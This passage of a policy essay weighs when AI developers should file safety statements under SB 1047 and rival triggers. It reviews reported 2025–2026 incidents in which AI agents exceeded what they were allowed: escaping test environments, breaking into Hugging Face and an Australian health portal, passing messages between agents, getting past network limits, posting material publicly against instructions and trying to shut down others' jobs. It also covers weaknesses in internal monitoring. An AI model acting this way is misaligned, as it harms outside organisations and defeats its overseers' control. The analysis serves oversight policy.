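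Tying the filing to first use avoids burdening early research. Training runs routinely fail partway through, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, and a developer that abandons a model before using it never has to file. The drawback is that nobody outside the company learns about a dangerous model that sits unused on its servers, where a thief could still copy it.

Finally, a model has only one first use, so the developer writes one statement, tied to one date. This is the weakest part of the case. Developers often build a "new" model by fine-tuning or combining old ones, or by adding software around them, so it isn't always clear when a first use has happened. Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. If AI models are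 more like bank products, a single statement will soon be out of date. That is a reason to require updates, but the developer still needs a set time to write the first version.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how much of this case depends on exposure:

hazard = capability × exposure × share of exposure left unguarded

Capability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the finished model. Exposure is the number of people and running copies of the model through which harm could reach the outside world, scaled so that a well-sealed training run equals 1. The unguarded share is the fraction of that exposure that no working safeguard covers. The numbers below are made up.

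| Stage | Capability | Exposure | Unguarded share | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Internal use | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Release | 1 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 |

The hazard rises about elevenfold when staff start using the model and another tenfold at release, even though the safeguards are much better by then. If the four stages lasted equally long, training and evaluation together would contribute less than 1% of the total hazard. If the regulator received the statement during internal use, most of the hazard would still lie ahead.

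Now suppose the company evaluates the model by running 1,000 copies as agents on computers poorly sealed off from the internet. The hazard of evaluation becomes 1 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, making it the most hazardous stage, ahead of release at 500 and internal use at 50. Training and evaluation make up 62% of the total hazard, and the company owes no statement during either.

The argument for first use therefore depends on containment, meaning that very little can get from the model to the outside world before staff start using it. The capability figures hardly matter, since raising training's from 0.8 to 1 would raise its hazard only from 0.72 to 0.9. But with 90% of exposure unguarded, evaluation becomes more hazardous than internal use once its exposure passes about 56, and more hazardous than release at about 556. The exposure figure of 1 for training may also be too low, because reinforcement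 learning, too, runs many copies of a model at once.

The choice of trigger depends less on the safeguards at release. If they left only 0.5% of exposure unguarded, the hazard of release would fall to 50, the same as for internal use, and a filing at first use would still cover both.

Containment sometimes fails. The Cato Institute refers to recent incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' test environments. Finding out how often this happens and how bad it is requires the incident record rather than invented numbers.

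### Computing power and the start of training

A law can also require a report when a company starts, or plans, a very large training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect such reports. Companies had to describe current and planned training, their protections for the training process and the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold partly addresses Newsom's later objection that small, specialised models can be dangerous too.

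Commerce then proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. Commerce would have replied with questions, and each company would have had 30 days to answer. The department estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It thought that between zero and 15 companies passed its thresholds for training runs and computing clusters. The government's uncertainty about how many companies it was dealing with is a fair argument for the rule.

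President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes oversight of advanced models under a later order, Executive Order 14409, as voluntary.

Reporting at the start of training gives a government the earliest warning. It would cover the badly sealed evaluation in the illustration, and a model that a company builds but never uses. But it can't include an assessment of the model, which doesn't exist yet. Commerce dealt with this by asking again each quarter.

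Supporters of a trigger based on computing power say it is unusually easy to check. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that computing power is fairly simple to define, measure and verify, and that it closely tracks capability for a given type of model. A high threshold also spares small developers automatically. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that very large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can see who is scaling up by following those resources. It limits this claim to a period when capability came mainly from the scale of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

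Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the link has since weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Counting the operations is also getting harder. For example, a regulator would have to decide whether to include computing power used for generating artificial training data or for failed runs.

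This criticism is right, but it isn't a reason to prefer first use. SB 1047 used computing power to decide which models needed a statement and first use to decide when it was due, so o1-mini would have fallen outside it too. A computing power threshold can be rough if it only triggers a short notice, because an unnecessary notice takes a few hours of work, while an unnecessary compliance statement takes up a senior officer's time and the regulator's.

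### A newly observed dangerous capability

A government worried about dangerous capabilities could ask companies to report them directly. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes telling the public when a company first observes a major new capability. The company would disclose only that it had reached the capability, not how, and a federal institute could share the news without naming the company.

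This trigger can apply before first use. In the illustration, a dangerous test result would lead to a report at the evaluation stage, when the hazard was 4.5, rather than after staff had started using the model and the hazard had risen to 50. The trigger would also apply to a model that becomes more capable after release, perhaps because someone has found a better way to run it. The disclosure could be a single paragraph, so it would take little effort to write.

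A trigger based on a model's dangerous abilities misses any ability that nobody tests for. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned in 2025 that if dangerous properties decide whether a law applies at all, companies have a perverse incentive not to look for them. That would be especially harmful while the public depends on the companies' own research to learn about the risks.

The warning is weaker where the law requires testing anyway, as SB 1047 would have done before first use. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves list disclosing risky new capabilities among the minimum duties a law might impose on a company that is covered for some other reason.

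A harder problem is that Kokotajlo and Ball would measure a "major" capability by the company's own safety plan, so a company could set very high thresholds and have little to report. It may also be unclear when the company first observed a capability. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1 of 50 attempts in February and 20 of 50 in April, reasonable people could disagree about which month counts. The date of first use can be disputed too, but a company can usually find out from its records when its engineers got access.

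### Fixed dates

With a calendar deadline, nobody has to decide whether an event has happened. The regulator knows when to expect a filing and notices if it doesn't arrive. Under Commerce's proposed rule, a company that had once reported a large training run would have had to write to Commerce in each of the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing to report, so a missing letter would have been a warning sign. Commerce also thought that regular dates would help companies plan the work.

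The drawback of filing by calendar date is delay. Suppose the invented company Fernley AI has to file only once a year, on January 15. If its staff start using Fernley-2 on March 1 and customers get it on June 1, the regulator first reads about the model ten and a half months after staff start using it and seven and a half months after customers do. With Commerce's quarterly dates, the regulator would read about it on April 15. But if staff had started on April 16, the next filing date would be July 15, when customers would already have had the model since June 1. With a first-use trigger and a 30-day limit, the regulator waits at most 30 days in either case.

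A calendar rule can make up for some of this by covering planned activity, as Commerce's did with training planned for the next six months. That works better for training runs, which companies book long in advance, than for internal use, which can start on the day someone turns on access.

Frequent filing dates also produce filings in which little has changed, and officials may start to skim them. Commerce would have let companies send a one-line notice in that case. Regular filings are much better at recording gradual change, such as a model growing from 300 users in March to 3,000 in September, because no single event marks it. California already requires large developers to send internal-use summaries, by default every three months.

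### Duties on the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than particular models. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A covered developer would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and on how it had tested for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm.

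Their best argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. One model might be able to act skilfully on its own but lack the knowledge of biological weapons that a weaker model in the same company has. Staff who connect the two could create a danger that an assessment of either model alone would miss. A first-use statement about the stronger model would probably not mention the weaker one.

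A company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with this trick, for instance by treating banks under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

Cheap models are a more serious difficulty. If a company that spends $50 million a year could build a model that helps with biological weapons, a spending test would not cover that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the largest developers would still need special rules then, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

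They also claim that their approach avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. It does for the regular reports, but for the reports in between, the company has to decide whether a decision is "major", which is at least as vague as "new". A company that has just given its engineers a slightly better model might honestly think the change too small to report. Under SB 1047, the first real use of a covered model triggers the filing, however minor the company thinks it is.

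The idea also has support outside the paper. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

### Combining the triggers

A regulator doesn't have to choose one of these. Suppose that Fernley started training Fernley-2 on September 1 and that its testers got their alarming biology results on February 10. Each trigger would then have told the regulator something different:

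| Trigger | When the regulator hears | What it learns | What it can't yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | September | A large run is under way, and how Fernley protects it | What the model can do |
| Dangerous capability | Mid-February | The model can help to plan a biological attack | Who will use it, and with which safeguards |
| First use | By March 31 | Fernley's assessment and the signed account of its checks | How the safeguards will hold up with customers |
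| Quarterly date | April 15 | What has changed since January | What happens before July |
| Major company decision | When Fernley judges a decision to be major | The decision and its risks | Anything that Fernley thought minor |

The main advantage of combining the triggers is that one filing can show that another is missing. If first use were the only trigger and Fernley filed nothing in April, the regulator couldn't tell whether it had no model, was still testing one, or had broken the law. If the regulator already had a notice of training from September, it could ask what became of the model. A company that stretched the word "evaluation" to avoid a first-use filing would still have to file on the next fixed date.

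SB 1047 already combined several triggers. It required statements at first use and every year, and a report within 72 hours of a safety incident. The incident report matters most for the badly sealed evaluation, because the definition of a safety incident, as thezvi quotes it, has no exception for testing. A report of an escape by 1,000 agents could therefore have reached the Attorney General before any first use. But the developer would have had to notice the escape, and the report would have come after the damage. A capability notice in February might have prompted questions about containment beforehand.

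The case against combining triggers is that officials have limited time and expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who themselves suggest two kinds of report, worry about spreading that expertise too thinly. Five full compliance statements for each model would waste it. It would be better for developers to file a few lines at the start of training, a paragraph when testers find a dangerous capability, the full signed statement at first use, and a list of changes on fixed dates. EU law already requires something like the first of these, a notice within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or the developer knows that it will.

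Extra triggers don't help with a model that falls outside the law altogether. If they all apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a small but capable model like o1-mini sets off none of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that US bills often add a test of computing cost or company revenue, which can narrow coverage further. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid that would widen coverage. Under it, once a developer has trained one model above 10^26 operations, the law covers its risky activities in general, including those that involve smaller models. A first-use filing could work the same way. OpenAI would then have owed a statement for o1-mini if any of its earlier models had passed the threshold.

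## Is first use the moment of greatest risk?

Tying a safety filing to first use makes most sense if a model can do little damage before then. With the invented numbers in the previous section, that was true only while the developer kept its tests isolated from the outside world. In 2026, developers sometimes failed to do this. In the best-documented incidents of that year, the model was in training or under evaluation when it got into other people's computers. Neither training nor evaluation would have triggered SB 1047's compliance statement.

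These incidents don't settle the question, because the main arguments about internal use concern harms that may come later or that nobody outside the company would see.

### The argued dangers of internal use

While a customer's copy of a model usually works on the customer's own files, a copy that the developer's staff use may work on the code that trains the next model, the tests used to decide whether that model is safe, or the systems that protect the weights. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this access makes internal models distinctively risky. If an internal model sabotaged safety research or its successor's training, the damage could build up over several generations of models and be hard to detect.

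Delaney and colleagues also argue that a malicious employee could misuse the helpful-only versions that some companies keep and no customer can buy. The employee could use one to plan an attack, or copy its weights and pass them to a foreign government. They mostly set aside hackers who have no inside help, since stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing one already on sale. That concession is fair, and it makes theft by outsiders a weak reason to single out internal use.

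Stix and colleagues focus on AI research done by AI systems. They worry that a company might unknowingly give this work to a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a model could gather computing power and permissions while doing its ordinary work. They also describe how a company's models could speed up its research so much that it gains enormous economic and political power before anyone outside notices. Delaney and colleagues add that automated research could move faster than people can check it, and that companies may hold back their best research models to avoid helping competitors.

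Charnock and colleagues attribute other parts of the case to two 2025 works. Chan's *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment* discusses models that pursue unintended goals on their own. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* discusses models that exploit their access to weights and training systems. Both also warn of theft and sabotage.

Once a model is on sale, customers, journalists and independent testers look for its faults, but they have little chance to catch faults in a model that stays inside the company.

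The arguments so far concern what could happen. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence on whether companies used their internal systems with minimal scrutiny. A little evidence has appeared since. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, who works at the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. A model might have been able to evade that monitoring, but nothing in their account suggests that one did.

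Most of these dangers would also grow over months of internal use. When Fernley AI, the invented company, first gives its engineers access to Fernley-2, the model has written none of the company's code and probably has few permissions. Six months later it may write most of the code, and staff may no longer read all of it. So even if internal use is the most dangerous stage, first use is only its beginning. This timing is an advantage for a filing, because the regulator would read the statement before the danger peaked.

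### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The main evidence on the 2026 incidents comes from the developers, chiefly in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) covers tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an Australian case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The Press Trust of India reported on a training run that OpenAI stopped in September.

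| Date | Stage | What happened | Had first use occurred? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported November 2025 | After release | Spies used Anthropic's Claude in a hacking campaign | Yes | Anthropic |
| From April 2026 | Evaluation | Three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three organisations | Not stated | Anthropic |
| May 13, 2026 | Training | An OpenAI agent used a stranger's access to the Hugging Face website to look for a file | Not stated | OpenAI |
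| Before July 20, 2026 | Evaluation | OpenAI's long-horizon model published its results on the public site GitHub, against instructions | Unclear | OpenAI |
| June 19, 2026 | Evaluation, according to OpenAI | An OpenAI agent read non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | Not stated | Information Age |
| July 8–13, 2026 | Evaluation | OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face | Arguable for the main model | OpenAI |
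| Reported August 4, 2026 | Evaluation by the British institute | Agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models acted without permission against real people and organisations | Not stated | Reuters |
| September 20, 2026 | Training | An OpenAI agent got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot | Not stated | Press Trust of India |

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the most serious of the 2026 cases. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. In the worst of Anthropic's three breaches, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it.

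The British tests also produced milder cases. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to open part of its test environment to the public internet. OpenAI reports that the attempt failed, though the institute considered it unsanctioned because it involved real outside services.

All seven cases from 2026 fall under training or evaluation, but three of them need a closer look.

The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was probably being evaluated. OpenAI's statement, in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, is that its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia "during an internal evaluation". The documents that Information Age describes fit this, since OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its evaluation and training runs. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent was researching public medical spending (Cyprus Mail's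 *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)), which could also describe real work for a member of staff, and so internal use. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls the event a training exercise in one sentence and an evaluation in another. SB 1047 exempts both training and evaluation, so the answer under it would be the same if this was training.

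**The long-horizon model.** OpenAI built this model, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, to work alone for very long periods. It posted to GitHub against OpenAI's instructions during an internal evaluation, although OpenAI describes the incident in an article about what it learned from internal use. The evaluation was based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to report only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment, then followed the contest's rules and posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and went on to set records with the idea.

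The same model did misbehave in ordinary internal use, and this is the best observed evidence for the arguments about that stage. OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had not revealed, and suspended staff access. It then replayed some of the sessions with new safeguards. In the replays, the model connected to other computers in its user's part of the network and tried to connect to some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason for either. In another session, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command failed to run. OpenAI judged these cases low-severity, and they stayed inside the company.

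This episode supports the idea that real use reveals dangers that testing misses. But a compliance statement written on the first day of internal use would have omitted those dangers too, because it would have relied on the same tests.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, but the main model may already have been in use. OpenAI says that "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used it for internal research. It doesn't say whether they were studying the model itself, which would probably still be exempt, or using it to research something else, which would mean that first use had already happened. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale by the time OpenAI published its report in late August, so it would have needed a statement at some point anyway.

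### Why the tests were so dangerous

OpenAI and Anthropic tested how well their models could break into computers by telling them to attack a target, with fewer safeguards than the versions paying customers use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its three cases.

OpenAI's internal users were better protected as well. Automatic monitors read its models' reasoning in most of its internal coding work and in many training runs, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In its later tests, a model tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

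The test itself made the incident worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up on them. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Many agents were also working at once and found a way to share discoveries, which let them do more together than any one could have alone.

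Anthropic's cases had a simpler cause. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Another noticed signs that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it wasn't. A third concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic attributes these cases more to failures in its procedures than to the models' values. That seems right for the third model, but it seems too charitable an explanation of the first model's behaviour.

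One of the dangers attributed to internal use did occur during these tests. On July 19, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model, from the same family as Astra, took control of a set of the company's research computers. Delaney and colleagues fear something similar from a model with access to its developer's systems, but these agents were under evaluation and took the access themselves. Anthropic says it ran its tests on separate computers with no route to its sensitive systems.

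Most of these weaknesses can be fixed. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools during training or evaluation. If such measures work, testing will become safer, and a larger share of future incidents may come from internal use or release. But the measures may not keep up with the risks. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

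### Would a compliance statement have been due?

None of the seven uses would normally have triggered a filing under SB 1047, because the models were in training or under evaluation. A regulator could have tried two arguments for requiring a statement about the Hugging Face model.

One argument is that a test with a route to the internet is not "reasonable" evaluation. This would be awkward to apply to Anthropic's cases, because the company believed that the test environment was sealed. A court would have to decide whether a contractor's honest mistake turns a test into a use. The statement would also come too late. If the break-in of July 11 was the first use, the statement was due by August 10, twenty days after OpenAI had told the public what happened.

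The other argument is that the staff research already counted as first use. OpenAI started training this model and several others in May or June. If staff had begun real work with it on June 15, for example, the statement would have been due by July 15, again after the break-in. The deadline would have fallen on or before July 11 only if they had started by June 11.

Even a statement made on time might not have helped. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. The company says the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July, and the officer signing a compliance statement might not have known about it either. But the officer would have had to assess how the safety protocol could fail and list the material reviewed. Someone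 preparing that list might have come across the team's observation, which is a real benefit of making a senior person sign, though it depends on luck.

The statement would also have covered only critical harms, and nothing in the disclosed accounts comes near that level. A developer could honestly have written that its model was unlikely to cause a critical harm, even if the model broke into another company a week later.

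### How much can these cases prove?

Seven cases are very few, and they are not independent. Anthropic found its three breaches in a search it began because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The search covered 141,006 runs of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. It could only find incidents that happened during evaluations. OpenAI's later review, which found the Medicare breach, covered billions of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age. Neither company has described a search of its internal use on anything like that scale.

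Incidents during testing are also easier to notice from outside. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If an internal model quietly weakened the safety tests for its successor, there would be no outside victim to report it. The harms that Delaney and colleagues and Stix and colleagues fear most are the least likely to appear in a list of disclosed incidents, so their absence is weak evidence that they are rare.

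The independent reviews also have limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13 of the Hugging Face incident. Their reviews therefore left out the warning signs in May and June and the agents' move into OpenAI's own computers on July 19. The list of incidents is probably incomplete too. ITPro mentions six more cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI revealed in September, and BOL News refers to worrying tests of Google's models without describing them.

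No one outside the companies knows how much testing and internal use there is. If a company's models spend a hundred times as many hours in training and testing as in staff use, most incidents would come from training and testing even if each hour of staff use were several times as dangerous.

The best reason to think that release is the most dangerous stage is that it gives access to people who mean to do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own. A criminal who buys access to a model chooses a target and intends to harm it, as in the espionage campaign of 2025. Release also reaches far more people, and harm is harder to stop once outsiders have the weights. OpenAI, by contrast, was able to stop all work with the model that attacked Hugging Face by July 25, less than a week after tracing the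 attack to its agents.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion. Delaney and colleagues write that staff had access from February 24, 2026, and that in April the company gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners but did not plan to sell it generally. The company feared that broad access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and web browsers. Evidently Anthropic thought the model was safe enough for its own staff but too dangerous for the public. However, the company benefits from internal use, so its judgement is not neutral.

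The answer therefore depends on what "greatest risk" means. Evaluation has the most disclosed break-ins, while release probably has the worst possible outcomes, at least for models that could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. First use is not the riskiest stage by either measure. It is still a sensible time to ask for a signed account, but if a legislature chose it because it thought earlier stages were safe, the events of 2026 have badly weakened that assumption.

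### Incident reports for the earlier stages

Supporters of first use reasonably reply that the statement was never meant to cover accidents in testing, because the law requires separate incident reports for those, due within 72 hours under SB 1047. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets limits between 2 and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

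The length of the deadline could have made a large difference in the Hugging Face case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up OpenAI's report as an admission that it had missed or failed to act on several signals. Suppose that the law had counted each of them as a reportable incident and that the deadline had run from the day on which someone at OpenAI first saw it:

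| Warning sign | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: a team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27: security staff trace suspicious activity to an evaluation but let it continue | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: staff find that agents have taken over an internal service | July 8 | July 20 |

Under a 72-hour limit, all three reports would have been due before the agents got into Hugging Face on July 11, but under a 15-day limit, only the first would have been. An official who read in June that agents were escaping from their tests could at least have asked why the tests were still running.

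None of these events had yet harmed anyone outside the company, so a law that covers only serious harm would not have required a report on them. Requiring a report on every near miss, however, might overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases. The staff who saw the first signs also did not understand what they meant. A useful compromise would be to require a report whenever a model gets out of an environment the developer meant to be sealed, whether or not it does any damage. That is a fairly clear event, and each of the three signs would plausibly have met the test.

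A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, but the company didn't find it until late July. Within days, it told the organisations it could reach, and it published an account on July 30, well before SB 53's 15-day deadline. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusion either. In a case like this, a duty to monitor tests while they run would have helped more than a duty to report.

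The Medicare case also went wrong after the breach was discovered. OpenAI had a record of the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. It told ITPro that it had been validating and investigating the facts. It sent the notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. A 15-day limit counted from August 12 would have required a report by August 27, but only if the law treated reading non-public statistics as serious enough to report. The breach might well not have qualified, since Cyprus Mail quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Even if it had, a report to a Californian office would not by itself have warned the Australian government.

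Incident reports also do nothing to make a test safe beforehand. The law would need an earlier duty for that, such as requiring developers to describe in their safety protocols how they will contain their most dangerous tests. SB 1047 already required a protocol before training, so this would have been a modest addition. The industry has accepted the principle in general terms. According to Delaney and colleagues, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models before they "deploy" them and, where appropriate, before and during training.

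The two kinds of filing can also work together. If Fernley had to report that Fernley-2 had changed a supplier's files without permission, the Attorney General could consult the March statement, which disclosed that the model had behaved the same way in tests.

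## When is the statement due, and when must it be repeated?

SB 1047 would have given a developer 30 days after first use to file its compliance statement. A legislature could instead require the statement months before first use, or on the same day. An earlier deadline gives the authority more chance to prevent harm, but the developer knows less about the model at that point and may have to delay its work while it waits for an answer.

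### Before, on the day or afterwards

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it begins manufacturing a new chemical for commercial purposes, and again within 30 days after it starts. The EPA can restrict or forbid production. Since 2016, the company has also had to wait for the agency's decision before starting, which often takes longer than 90 days. The second notice is shorter and includes the start date, which SB 1047 did not require.

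The chemicals rules exempt substances that a company makes in small quantities solely for research and development, under the supervision of a qualified person. "Solely" limits the purpose in much the same way as "exclusively" in SB 1047. But the chemicals rules also limit the amount to what the research reasonably needs, whereas SB 1047 set no explicit limit on how much a developer could run a model for evaluation.

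A company may sell the same chemical for decades, so a 90-day wait at the start matters relatively little, but developers replace frontier models much faster. The EPA also has long experience with standard toxicity tests, while California's Attorney General would have had to find people who could judge whether a model's test results were convincing. Without those people, a 90-day wait would have delayed the model but not made anyone safer.

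The rules for dietary supplements are closer to SB 1047. A firm that sells a supplement with a claim such as "supports healthy joints" must notify the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of first marketing it with that claim. Someone at the firm signs the notice and certifies that the firm has evidence for the claim, but the firm doesn't send the evidence to the agency. The agency doesn't approve the claim in advance, so any objection comes when the product is already on sale, though shops can still take it off their shelves.

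A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that outsiders have downloaded. A statement made 30 days after the weights are released therefore comes too late to keep them from outsiders.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, have a tighter deadline. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must file within ten working days of launching it and include its own assessment of the algorithm. It must report any change to the filed details within ten working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. SB 1047 did not require a notice of closure, so if an annual statement was missing, the Attorney General could not have told whether the developer had withdrawn the model or broken the law.

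SB 1047 required the developer to assess the model and put safeguards in place before using it, so the 30 days mainly gave the company time to write the statement and the signing officer time to check it. If the statement had been due on the day of first use, that work would have delayed the model's use, probably by days or weeks rather than months.

The bill also required the developer to send the Attorney General a redacted copy of its safety protocol before training began. This filing and the later statement resemble the pair of notices for chemicals, except that the protocol could describe only a plan and nobody had to approve it.

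### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the effect of these choices. Its *System Card* (2026) says that staff got access to an early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7. The dates below assume that staff used the early version for non-exempt purposes on the first day, and that the announcement was also the first release.

| Deadline | Date for Mythos Preview | Compared with the announcement |
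|---|---|---|
| 90 days before first use | November 26, 2025 | 132 days before |
| Day of first use | February 24 | 42 days before |
| 10 working days after first use | March 10 | 28 days before |
| 30 days after first use, as in SB 1047 | March 26 | 12 days before |
| 30 days after release | May 7 | 30 days after |

The first assumption is plausible but not certain, because giving staff access doesn't prove that they did real work that day. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists research, model training, security and deployment safeguards among the model's internal uses. Some of these uses could be exempt, such as work on Mythos Preview's own training, but it is hard to see how all of them could be. The list also describes uses in April, not on February 24. Still, SB 1047's deadline would have fallen before the announcement as long as real work had begun by March 7.

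The release date is less certain. According to the system card, Anthropic shared early versions with some outside pilot users, but the card gives no dates. If those users were doing more than testing, the first release came before April 7, and a deadline based only on release would also have fallen before May 7.

A statement on March 26 would have given the Attorney General 12 days before the announcement. That is enough time to ask the company questions, but very little to understand the tests and prepare a case for an injunction, which the bill would have let the office seek. Anthropic published its system card of about 245 pages on the day of the announcement, so the Attorney General's advantage over an ordinary reader would have lasted less than two weeks. The advantage would have been larger with a company that publishes less.

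What Anthropic knew on each date matters at least as much. Before opening access, it kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen quick assessments, including replaying a week of real staff requests under monitoring. The group found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing its own goals and recommended going ahead.

The review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model. An early version was asked to stop one evaluation job and shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. Another time, it posted internal technical material on a public site against the user's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and wrote that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them.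 It changed the training several times in response.

This is good evidence for setting the deadline some time after first use. A statement filed on February 24 would have relied on the 24-hour review and whatever earlier tests Anthropic had. By March 26, the company had observed the model in use for a month. The incidents fell far short of SB 1047's definition of critical harm, but they would have been relevant to the part of the statement on how the safety protocol might fail.

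However, SB 1047 did not require a developer to use the 30 days in this way. The statement had to give the outcome of the assessment made before first use, and a developer could have filed it on the first day. A legislature that wants evidence from early use should require it explicitly, and perhaps set a minimum wait as well as a maximum.

Anthropic's voluntary policy also sets a 30-day period. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the version then in force required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a model's risks within 30 days of some internal deployments. Counted from February 24, that period also ended on March 26, and Anthropic published its discussion on April 7. The post adds that giving outside customers early research access might have counted as a public deployment, in which case the discussion was due immediately.

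Whether Anthropic was late may depend on when the 30 days started. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, quotes the policy as covering internal models when Anthropic "determine[s]" that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. If the 30 days run from that determination, Anthropic partly controls its own deadline. SB 1047 avoided this problem by counting from when the model was used.

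### Other internal-only periods

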